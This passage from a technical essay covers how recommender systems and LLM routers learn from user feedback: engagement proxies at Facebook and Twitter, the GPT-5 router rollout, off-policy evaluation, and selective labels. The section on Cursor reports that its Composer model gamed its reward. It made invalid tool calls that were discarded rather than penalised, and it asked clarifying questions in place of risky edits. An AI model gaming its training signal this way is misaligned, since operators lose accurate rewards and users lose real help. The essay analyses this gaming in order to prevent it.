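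Each step brought the signal closer to what viewers think of a video, but after the last one the recommender raises its score by finding videos that a model predicts people will like. Those predictions can be wrong in ways that the few survey responses don't show. A false video can also get a high star rating if viewers enjoy it. Goodrow's account comes from the company and gives no figures for how satisfaction changed, so it is better evidence of what YouTube tried than of how well it worked.

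### Facebook's points and Twitter's ranking

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", on the view that talking with friends does people more good than scrolling past videos. To put this goal into practice, it scored posts by the interactions they received. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the scheme from internal documents in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment or message earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points for how close the people were.

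Under these weights, a quarrel with ten long comments counts as much as 300 likes. The company's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had adapted, and the team running one Polish party's accounts estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 percent. The signal had failed the third question, because anger increases comments as reliably as friendship does and suppliers of content had learned this.

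A later change is better evidence than the memos because the company measured its effects. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's data scientists had found posts with many angry reactions disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" reactions worth two likes each. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not fall. This suggests that some of the earlier harm had brought Facebook no extra activity. Because several weights changed together, the improvement may not be due to the angry reaction alone. The findings come from leaked documents, and outsiders have not been able to repeat the analysis.

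In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an outside study of Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that its engagement-based ranking chose for users with the latest tweets from accounts those users followed. They preregistered the analysis. Around 800 users judged tweets from both lists, so differences between people cannot explain the result. Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological list, and 46 percent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users reported that the hostile tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had picked for them.

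Milli and colleagues then calculated what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Angry, partisan and hostile content declined, but users might also have seen more content that agreed with their existing views. A survey of what users want wouldn't reveal that problem, because people who like agreement will report being satisfied with it. The calculation also used tweets already collected, so it doesn't show how writers would have changed their tweets once the ranking went live. The Polish party's experience suggests that some would have.

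### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

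The first two signals are usage feedback, so the table's questions apply to them. At launch, only paid plans had a menu for choosing a model, so switches would have come mostly from paying customers, while the router also served everyone else. A switch also has at least two meanings, since a user may leave the fast model to get a better answer or leave the reasoning model to get a faster one. Correctness differs from usage feedback because it can reveal errors that users miss. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it measured correctness or how it weighted the signals, and the weighting could determine whether such a router behaves like the one in the fast-and-slow example.

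After the launch went badly, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for paying users and fixed faulty routing within days. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm it. Any feedback from that week would have reflected the router's bugs and people's attachment to the old model as well as the router's policy.

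On 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan. The programmer Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to get a stronger model. But the figures count people rather than requests, so someone who got one reasoning answer in fifty requests counts fully. They also don't isolate the router's effect, because OpenAI was raising the limits on reasoning at the same time, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) describes. Most importantly, they measure how much reasoning people received, not whether they got better answers.

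OpenAI then withdrew automatic switching in stages, as the release notes record:

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking | More control for some people |
| 11 December 2025 | Free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, lose automatic switching and get the fast model by default | "To maximize choice" |
| 10 January 2026 | The reasoning model thinks for less time on two settings | "users prefer faster responses" |
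| 17 March 2026 | Auto becomes an option inside a configuration menu | A simpler menu |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro users lose automatic switching, except for safety | None |

The December change drew the most attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays WIRED's report that an unnamed source familiar with the matter blamed the router for lower daily active user numbers. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and people apparently did not want to wait. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return once the technology improved.

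If the source is right, this is an unusual Goodhart case, because the router's own signals may have been fine, or even improving, while a number the company cared about more was falling. Daily active users is itself a proxy, and the Bing example shows why it is hard to interpret. Some people may have left because the assistant was too slow to be useful, which would mean the service had failed. Others may have stayed away the next day because an answer had settled their question, which would also lower the count but would not be a failure.

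Another possible explanation is cost. Reasoning is expensive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on free users not to notice which model they had. This fits the order of events, since free users lost the router nine months before Plus and Pro subscribers did. The two explanations are compatible, since a company could easily want a change that both saved money and raised daily use.

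Another possibility is that OpenAI always meant the router to be temporary. At launch, the *GPT-5 system card* announced a plan to merge the models' capabilities into a single model. A router has less to do when the models it chooses between can adjust their own effort, and by November 2025 the fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, could decide when to think. Auto still routed prompts between it and the reasoning model, an arrangement Willison found more confusing than the original.

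By the end of October 2026, most ChatGPT users chose for themselves how much the model thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for thinking effort on paid plans and a "Think" button for Free and Go users. ChatGPT can still switch Plus and Pro users automatically for safety purposes, and on the Business plan it can add reasoning even when the user has selected the fast setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

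The case shows that a company can include measured correctness among a router's training signals and still withdraw the router for reasons unrelated to correctness. An operator should therefore write down, along with the goal, which number would lead her company to switch the router off. If that number is daily use, it is part of the real objective whether or not it appears in the reward. The case doesn't show that tuning on feedback made the router worse, or that removing it made ChatGPT better. Either conclusion would require graded answers from two randomly chosen groups of users, one with the router and one without, and OpenAI's public explanations contain no such comparison. The claim that the number of daily users fell because of the router isn't established either, since it rests on one unnamed person.

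### Behaviour and considered judgement

In explaining the December change, OpenAI assumes that users' behaviour and feedback determine what the service should do. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report. Operators disagree about which should define the goal. The fast-and-slow example has so far reflected one side of this disagreement, since its goal is correct answers regardless of what users think of the wait.

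One argument for using behaviour as the feedback signal is that people give something up when they make a choice, but not when they state an opinion. People say in surveys that they want documentaries and then watch comedies, and the survey answer is not obviously the better guide to what they really want. The user also knows things that the designer doesn't, such as how urgent the question is and whether a rough answer will do, and the designer has tastes and interests of her own. OpenAI promised "expert-level responses" from GPT-5, but many of its regular users wanted the personality of GPT-4o back. It seems paternalistic for a company to overrule millions of people because it considers correctness more important than they do.

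However, a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person noticed, given what she believed about them. According to Altman's figures, fewer than 1 percent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before the router. If the rest knew about reasoning models and rejected them, the router imposed long waits on people who had already decided against them. If they had never found the menu or didn't know what a reasoning model was, the router gave them something they might have wanted all along. The Decoder takes the second view, holding that most users don't know the models differ. The figure alone is consistent with both explanations. Low use of the "Think" button today is too, because most people keep the default.

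A user may also know all the options and, out of impatience, choose against her own judgement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who keeps scrolling on impulse but judges on reflection whether the time was worth it. A platform that learns only from her scrolling can raise engagement while making her worse off. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on smartphone use. When people could limit their own future screen time, their use fell substantially, which suggests they had been using their phones more than they wished. The paper also uses a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

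That result is the best reply to the charge of paternalism, because the participants were overruling themselves. But it concerns the temptation to stay too long on social media, and the temptation to leave a slow assistant too early may not be as strong. Many people who want a fast answer have asked a simple question, and the fast model in the example gets 95 percent of those right.

An operator can test whether users who skip the wait prefer the quick answer or don't realise how often it is wrong. She takes a random sample of hard requests, gets both models' answers, and shows each user the two answers with their waiting times and any errors marked. She then asks which answer the user would rather have had. If, say, 70 percent of those who pressed a button to skip the wait still choose the quick answer, their behaviour was a decent guide to their preferences, and the operator should give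 errors less weight for those requests. If only 20 percent do, the skipping reflected ignorance of how often the quick answer was wrong. People who have just seen a marked error may overrate their willingness to wait. Asking another group to set a rule in advance, such as "take up to a minute on questions about my taxes", would give a second estimate with a different bias.

Averages can also hide differences between users. In January 2026, OpenAI cut thinking time because users preferred speed, and accidentally also reduced the "Extended" setting, which people choose because they want longer thinking. Most users' preference for speed was not evidence about this minority. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, 25 days after reducing it.

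The same caution applies to defaults. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default permission for new health data connections so that ChatGPT could use the data without asking each time, and it pointed out that more than 70 percent of users had already chosen this setting. That figure is a reasonable argument that the change is convenient, but it doesn't measure how much the change might harm the remaining users, who can reverse it only if they know about it.

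Users' behaviour deserves most weight where they can quickly judge the result and are the ones harmed by a bad one. A person who asked for "Frozen" knows within seconds whether she has the right one, and designers should not overrule her. Behaviour deserves less weight where errors stay hidden or show up late, as with a wrong answer about a drug dose. Where the harm falls on other people, neither users' behaviour nor their considered opinion is enough, since they may enjoy hostile posts about their political opponents and, on reflection, still approve of doing so. OpenAI treats one part of ChatGPT's routing this way. In September 2026 it left the choice between fast and slow answers to Plus and Pro users, but it kept automatic switching for safety regardless of user preference.

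## Turning usage logs into training labels

After choosing her signals, an operator has to turn a log of clicks, pauses and repeated questions into one reward per request. She has to decide, for example, how long to wait for a reaction and which rows to leave out. Each of these small decisions can change which model the router selects. Cursor, which makes a code editor, discovered this when its model began to avoid low rewards by producing rows that the company's software discarded.

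### What each row has to record

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird et al., 2016) describes a general service that Microsoft built for contextual bandits. At each decision, the service logs the request's features $x$, the chosen option $a$ and the *propensity* $p$, which is the policy's probability of choosing that option. It attaches the reward $r$ later.

The timing matters because other software keeps changing the data. If a row points to the customer's account instead of copying the relevant details, a customer who upgrades her plan after a good answer will appear in training as someone who already had the expensive plan. The router will then learn from information that was not available when it made its choice.

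Overrides cause a similar error. On Microsoft's news site MSN, editors sometimes lock a story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues report that typical systems then record only the editors' choice. A chat assistant has overrides too, such as a rule that sends every request to the slow model when the fast one is down. If the log pairs the slow model with the router's original probability of 0.1, the propensity is wrong, because the slow model was certain to answer during the outage. The log should keep both the router's choice and the model that answered.

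### How long to wait and what silence means

Some reactions arrive sooner than others, which can mislead a system that learns from each one as it comes in. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets its clicks quickly and so looks better than it is. Their service instead holds every row for the same fixed time (10 minutes at MSN) and then gives it a default reward, such as 0, if no reaction has arrived.

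A uniform wait can still be too short. Suppose two skills each satisfy 80 percent of users, who confirm this by clicking. All of the first skill's confirmations arrive within 10 minutes, but half of the second's take longer. With a 10-minute wait, the measured success rates will be 80 and 40 percent. To choose the wait, an operator can track a few thousand log rows for a month and see when reactions to each option stop arriving. However, a long wait delays the reward, and the router may have changed several times before it arrives.

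Most users never react to the answers they see. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that users of a commercial system voted on fewer than 0.001 percent of the answers they saw. At that rate, ten million answers would get fewer than 100 votes. The operator therefore has to decide how to label answers without votes, and that decision can outweigh everything else in the log. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 50 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. The success rate is 5 percent if answers without votes count as failures, 98 percent if they count as successes, and 71 percent if they are dropped.

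Routing requires only a correct ranking of the options, but how silent rows are counted can change the ranking too. The earlier ratings example dropped the silent rows, which put the warmer of two equally good models well ahead. Counting silence as success correctly ties them at 99.7 percent, since each drew 300 thumbs down from 100,000 answers. In the fast-and-slow example, however, counting silence as success moved the hard requests to the worse model. The right rule depends on who stays silent, and an operator can find out which rule fits by grading a random sample of silent rows for each option.

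A labelling rule that looks harmless can favour one kind of answer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that logs a suggestion as rejected if the user has not pressed the Tab key within 10 seconds. Long suggestions take longer to read, so this rule will tend to count against them whether or not they are correct.

### Correcting for the routes not taken

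Only the chosen route receives feedback, so the log is a biased sample of each model's performance. Suppose a router handles 100 simple requests and 100 hard ones. It sends a simple request to the slow model with probability 0.1 and a hard one with probability 0.5. The slow model answers 10 simple requests, satisfying 9 users, and 50 hard ones, satisfying 30. Its satisfaction rate in the log is 39 out of 60, or 65 percent, but the router gave it mostly hard requests. If it had answered all 200 requests, it would have satisfied about 90 percent of the users with simple requests and 60 percent of those with hard ones, or 75 percent overall.

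The *inverse-propensity estimate* recovers this figure from the log. For a new policy $\pi$ that picks one option per request, it is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}}{p_t}\, r_t ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the new policy would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise. Rows in which the two policies disagree drop out, and each remaining row stands in for the similar requests that went elsewhere. A simple request that had a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the slow model counts ten times, and a hard one counts twice:

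$$\hat{V} = \frac{9/0.1 + 30/0.5}{200} = \frac{90 + 60}{200} = 0.75 .$$

This is *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how a new policy would perform from logs that another policy produced. The estimate is right on average as long as the propensities are correct and the old router had some chance of picking every option the new policy would choose. One log can be used to score many candidate policies, whereas an A/B test needs fresh traffic for each.

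Inverse propensity weighting increases the variance of the estimate. With rewards of 0 or 1, a request whose success rate is $q$ and whose propensity is $p$ contributes a variance of $q/p - q^2$, which is 8.19 for each simple request in the example and 0.84 for each hard one. The standard error of the estimate is therefore $\sqrt{(819 + 84)/200^2}$, or 15 points, compared with about 3 points if the slow model had answered all 200 requests. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the simple requests, because the slow model answered only 10 of them and one more unhappy user among those 10 would move the estimate by 5 points. With 20,000 requests the standard error would be 1.5 points.

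Engineers often limit this variance by capping the weights, which is called *clipping*. With a cap of 5, the estimate becomes (9 × 5 + 30 × 2) / 200, or 52.5 percent. The standard error drops from 15 points to 8.5, but the estimate is 22.5 points too low on average, so clipping makes it less accurate overall here. Clipping is more useful when a few rows have weights in the hundreds.

The direction of the error depends on how the operator defines the reward. If she counts satisfied users, clipping makes rarely tried options look worse than they are, which at least favours leaving the router unchanged. If she counts dissatisfied users as a penalty, clipping makes those options look better than they are. With the same cap and log, the estimate is (1 × 5 + 20 × 2) / 200, or 22.5 percent dissatisfied, when the true figure is 25 percent. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 150, instead of the number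 of requests makes the two estimates consistent, at 70 percent satisfied and 30 percent dissatisfied, but each is still 5 points off.

None of this works on a router that always picks the option it scores highest, because the options it rejects have a propensity of zero and never appear in the logs. Agarwal and colleagues show that the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of $\epsilon N$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability of any option and $N$ is the number of requests. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore requires ten times as many requests for the same precision. MSN picks a story at random a third of the time. Few chat assistants could reasonably randomise that much, since a bad answer harms the user more than a dull headline does.

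### Rows that Cursor threw away

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its model for writing and editing code, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result on benchmarks before release. Composer is the model that answers users rather than a router, but both faults that Cursor reports arose in converting logs into rewards, a step that a router also needs.

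In an A/B test, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and the company gives no sample size or margin of error. The first two figures measure much the same reactions that the training rewarded, so they show that the training produced more of the reactions it aimed for, but they are weaker evidence that the code improved.

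Composer does much of its work through tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those calls never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer would succeed at a task 30 percent of the time. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In this type of training, dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so a broken call that gets dropped is better rewarded than an honest attempt. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures, which gives the attempt the higher expected reward again.

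This mistake is easy to repeat with router logs, because timeouts and crashes look like bad data. Suppose a skill crashes on 30 requests out of 100 and satisfies 63 of the other 70 users. Removing the crashes raises its success rate from 63 to 90 percent, which puts it ahead of a skill that never crashes and satisfies 80 users out of 100. The router in *OrcaRouter* avoids this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model returns malformed output or refuses a request because of a rate limit. An operator who drops rows should at least count the dropped rows for each option.

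Cursor also made a subtler mistake. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for rejected code by not writing any. Composer started to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, since a good assistant asks when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage it from asking more. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't intervened. They changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but don't say how.

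An operator can deliberately choose the reward for doing nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example for Cursor's autocomplete model, which suggests the user's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user will accept with probability $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.25, so the model should stay silent when $p$ is lower. The reward in actual use is more complicated. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users got roughly the same help with fewer interruptions, which is what Cursor wanted, but the acceptance rate alone would make the improvement look much larger.

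### Whether real users catch the gaming

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live feedback increases the risk of a model gaming its reward, since every step from data collection to scoring can contain a loophole. But they argue that such gaming is also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

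That last step assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in dispute. The two examples also don't show users catching the model. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how the broken tool calls were discovered.

The argument holds for failures that users can see. If an edit stops a program from running, the developer will probably find out within minutes and undo it, and a simulated user might have reacted less realistically. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and nobody may have noticed a security hole by then, so an edit that introduces one stays in the code and counts as a success. The users in the fast-and-slow example were also trying to get something done, and the worse model still scored higher.

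The designers of a simulation can include tests with known answers, and so penalise faults that no user would spot. Cursor's benchmarks before each release provide some of this protection if they test for the faults that users miss. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose more failures, but only those that have appeared by the time the user judges the result.

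### An escalation classifier that learns from complaints

Users' uneven complaints can do more damage to a classifier than to a router that chooses between two fairly good models. Suppose a health insurer's assistant uses a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a message describes an emergency, and sends the message to a nurse if $p$ is above a threshold chosen by the operator.

People whom the assistant sends to a nurse for no reason have to wait in a queue, and 30 percent of them complain. Of those with a real emergency that the assistant missed, only 2 percent complain, perhaps because they never learn that they should have seen a nurse, or because they have more urgent things to do. Escalating a message leads to $0.30(1-p)$ expected complaints and not escalating leads to $0.02p$. To minimise complaints, the classifier should therefore escalate only when

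$$p > \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.02} \approx 0.94 .$$

The designer thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability that a message is an emergency, the expected loss is $1-p$ for escalating and $10p$ for not escalating, so the threshold for escalating is $1/11$, or about 0.09. The table compares the two rules for 1,000 messages at each probability.

| Probability of an emergency | Complaints if all go to a nurse | Complaints if none do | Designer's cost if all go to a nurse | Designer's cost if none do |
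|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 285 | 1 | 950 | 500 |
| 0.20 | 240 | 4 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 0.50 | 150 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 19 | 50 | 9,500 |

The two rules disagree when the probability that a message is an emergency is between 0.09 and 0.94. For messages with a 50% chance of being emergencies, the classifier that minimises complaints ignores 500 real emergencies per 1,000 messages to avoid 140 complaints. This can happen even if its probability estimates are perfectly accurate, so a more accurate classifier would not fix it.

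The operator can correct the labels in the same way as the propensities, by weighting each complaint to account for people who had the same problem but didn't complain. A complaint about a missed emergency represents 50 cases, and one about a false alarm represents 3.3. Because a missed emergency is also ten times as harmful, a complaint about one should weigh 150 times as much as a complaint about a false alarm, which brings the threshold back to 0.09.

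However, the correction depends on the 2 percent figure being accurate. If the true rate is 1 percent, a weight of 150 gives a threshold of 0.17, and the classifier will miss emergencies that the designer wanted it to catch. The designer can't estimate the rate from complaints alone, because the people who didn't complain left no record, so somebody has to review messages that the classifier did not escalate.

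### Outcomes that nobody sees

The nurse can record whether each message that reaches her was a real emergency, which gives the operator much better labels than complaints do. But she sees only the messages the classifier escalates, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as having to evaluate a decision system with data collected under the system one wants to improve.

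The standard example is bail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, citing Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). A court that wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear can learn only from those whom judges released, since nobody knows what the others would have done. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the data include everything the judge knew. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, reweighting cannot help because there are no such cases to reweight.

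Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining can move a model further from the best one. In lending terms, suppose 90 percent of applicants are of type A and 10 percent are of type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and some limit. Raising it increases the predicted chance that type B will repay and lowers the prediction for type A by the same amount. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best value would be 0, because type A is much larger. But if the lender starts with any value above 0 and lends only to applicants whose predicted chance is at least 50 percent, it lends only to type B. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes $\theta$ to the limit. The lender ends up as far from the best model as the setup allows, and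 as confident as it can be in refusing type A applicants, who would all have repaid but never received loans.

The model in this proof is too crude to fit both groups, which exaggerates the effect, but the same mechanism applies to the nurse. If the classifier escalates only above 0.94, she labels only the most obvious emergencies, and retraining on those labels gives the classifier no information about doubtful cases. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming the worst, within known bounds, about unobserved cases. In their lending experiments, this came close to the results of training with every label. But it requires credible bounds, and an insurer may have none for an emergency it has never looked for.

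An operator can randomise, a simpler remedy that a court lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a policy's performance can be estimated exactly, given enough data, under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of seeing the outcome must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being seen. Judges may violate the first condition by reacting to things the record omits, such as how a defendant behaves in court, whereas software that picks messages at random satisfies both conditions by design.

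For instance, the insurer could send the nurse a random 1 percent of the messages that the classifier would not escalate. If she finds 5 emergencies among 1,000 such messages, each stands for 100, so the classifier is missing about 500 in 100,000. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 220, but counting complaints would have given an estimate of 10. If the insurer trains the classifier on these labels, it needs a separate sample to evaluate the result.

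A feedback loop loses information at two points. The log contains feedback only on the option the router tried, and only if the user reacted. The operator controls the router's choice and can log its probability, so an inverse-propensity estimate corrects for the first loss. But she doesn't control or know the probability that a user reacts, which may depend on the quality she is trying to measure.

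### Labels from rephrased requests

When a user rephrases a failed request, the log sometimes shows what they wanted as well as that the first attempt failed. Search engines made use of this early. *Query Chains* describes how to detect a series of reformulated searches and turn it into training preferences between results. People rarely look past the top few results, so a single search gives feedback only on those. A chain can connect the failed search to a result the user found later.

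Amazon applied a related idea to Alexa. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) gives the example of a request that Alexa transcribed as "play maj and dragons" and found nothing for. Some customers repeated the request more clearly and got the band Imagine Dragons. The system uses these successful retries to learn how to rewrite the failed request, so that the next customer gets the music the first time. The labels come from customers, who know what they meant, so no annotator has to work out what "maj and dragons" means.

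But other customers gave up, and they provide no such label. If people give up most often on unusual requests, the system will improve most for popular ones. The last request in a chain may also be a compromise. If someone asks three times for an obscure live recording and then settles for the studio version, the chain looks just like a successful correction. A system that learns from it will send the next person who asks for the live recording straight to the studio version. That would reduce rephrasing, so the metric would improve even though the system had learned the wrong answer.

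Before using a chain of corrections as a label, an operator can require that several users independently made the same correction, and can ask a sample of them whether the final result was what they had originally wanted. Neither check covers users who gave up, so the operator would also have to grade sessions that ended after a single failed attempt.

### What current LLM routers learn from

Routers for language models have the same gaps in their logs, and researchers have recently proposed several ways to handle them. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* learns only from the results of the model it chose for each prompt. Its reward combines a quality score with a penalty for cost, weighted by the user's preference between the two. In the tests it beat two routers trained on every model's score for every prompt, which suggests that a router can perform well with partial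 feedback.

*OrcaRouter* reports less encouraging results. Four versions that started from nothing and learned only from their own choices scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a benchmark that combines accuracy and cost. Sending every request to one cheap model scored 70.3. The version that its developers submitted scored 72.1, after a warm-up in which they ran every model on a set of prompts and recorded all the rewards. The two papers used different methods and benchmarks, so they don't establish how much partial feedback reduces performance. But most operators can afford this kind of warm-up, and it gives the router a sensible starting point before it experiments on users.

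Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, use predictions to fill in some of the missing rewards. After the chosen model has answered, a separate model trained on past data estimates what some of the other models would have earned. This speeds up the router's learning if the predictions are good but skews its routing if they are not, so one version of the method also runs an ordinary bandit alongside and relies more on whichever does better. Because it compares the two using observed rewards, it can detect bad predictions but not whether the rewards themselves are a poor proxy for the real goal.

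Another approach is to ask for comparisons. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, note that users may be unwilling to give feedback or unable to put a number on their satisfaction. Their router gets answers from two models and learns which one the user prefers. If the models' utilities for that request are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the user is assumed to choose the first with probability

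$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}},$$

so a difference of 1 means a 73 percent chance. Since the same person judges both answers, it no longer matters that some users give everything a thumbs up. The cost is a second answer for each comparison. Chiang and colleagues also point out that users may be unable to check whether an answer is correct. A comparison doesn't solve that, because someone who can't check either answer will probably choose by tone or length.

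Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* that users generally don't evaluate responses. Their router can buy up to $m$ ratings from people or a stronger model, and it uses them on the past requests it would learn the most from. The guaranteed limit on its losses is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving that limit takes four times as many ratings. Because the router chooses what gets rated, it doesn't matter which users would have stayed silent. Of these methods, this one comes closest to solving the insurer's problem, provided the paid raters can recognise a good answer.

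*Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (2026) instead uses a user's retries as the signal. It leaves the effects of waiting time, patience and the effort of rewording to future work, although these largely determine whether a user retries or gives up.

| Router | What it learns from | Where the feedback in its tests came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* | Score and cost of the chosen model | Replayed benchmark logs, with randomly drawn user preferences |
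| *OrcaRouter* | All models' rewards in a warm-up, then the chosen model's | Replayed benchmark prompts; no updates during the final test |
| Sridhar and colleagues | The chosen model's reward, plus predictions for others | Benchmarks |
| Chiang and colleagues | Preferences between two answers | Two benchmark datasets |
| Wei and colleagues | A limited number of purchased ratings | A dataset of answers that GPT-4 had judged |
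| *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* | Users' repeated attempts | Synthetic data, benchmark datasets and logs of real conversations |

*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* also includes a test on what it calls a real-world routing task. The clearest evidence from live users comes from other kinds of systems, including Alexa, where Amazon ran a routing experiment, and the MSN news page. At MSN, learning from clicks raised the click rate on the most prominent stories by more than 25 percent over two weeks, while sessions per user held steady or rose.

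A replayed benchmark hides the scores of the models that the router did not choose, as in real use. But the chosen model always gets a score, usually from an answer key or a strong judge, while real users miss some errors and sometimes give no feedback. Before trusting the result, an operator can simulate missed errors by changing wrong answers' scores in the logs to "satisfied" as often as her own users would miss them, say 20 percent of the time for simple requests and 80 percent for hard ones. She then retrains the router on the changed logs and checks its choices against the original scores. If it now tends to choose a model with lower original scores, it would probably do the same with real users.

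## Deciding how strongly to optimise the signal

Even well-made labels contain errors that an operator cannot remove, such as wrong answers that no user noticed. The operator therefore has to decide how strongly to optimise the router for reward. Most of the evidence comes from training language models, where stronger optimisation usually makes answers better at first and then worse. Some of the usual safeguards are more useful for a router that picks from a short list than for a language model, and others are less useful.

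### How the true score rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its scores and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked both reward models' scores. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, represents the goal, and the small model's score is the proxy.

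One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the operator keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. To measure how far this moves the system, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

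It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They define the distance $d$ as the square root of this divergence, and find that the gain in the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

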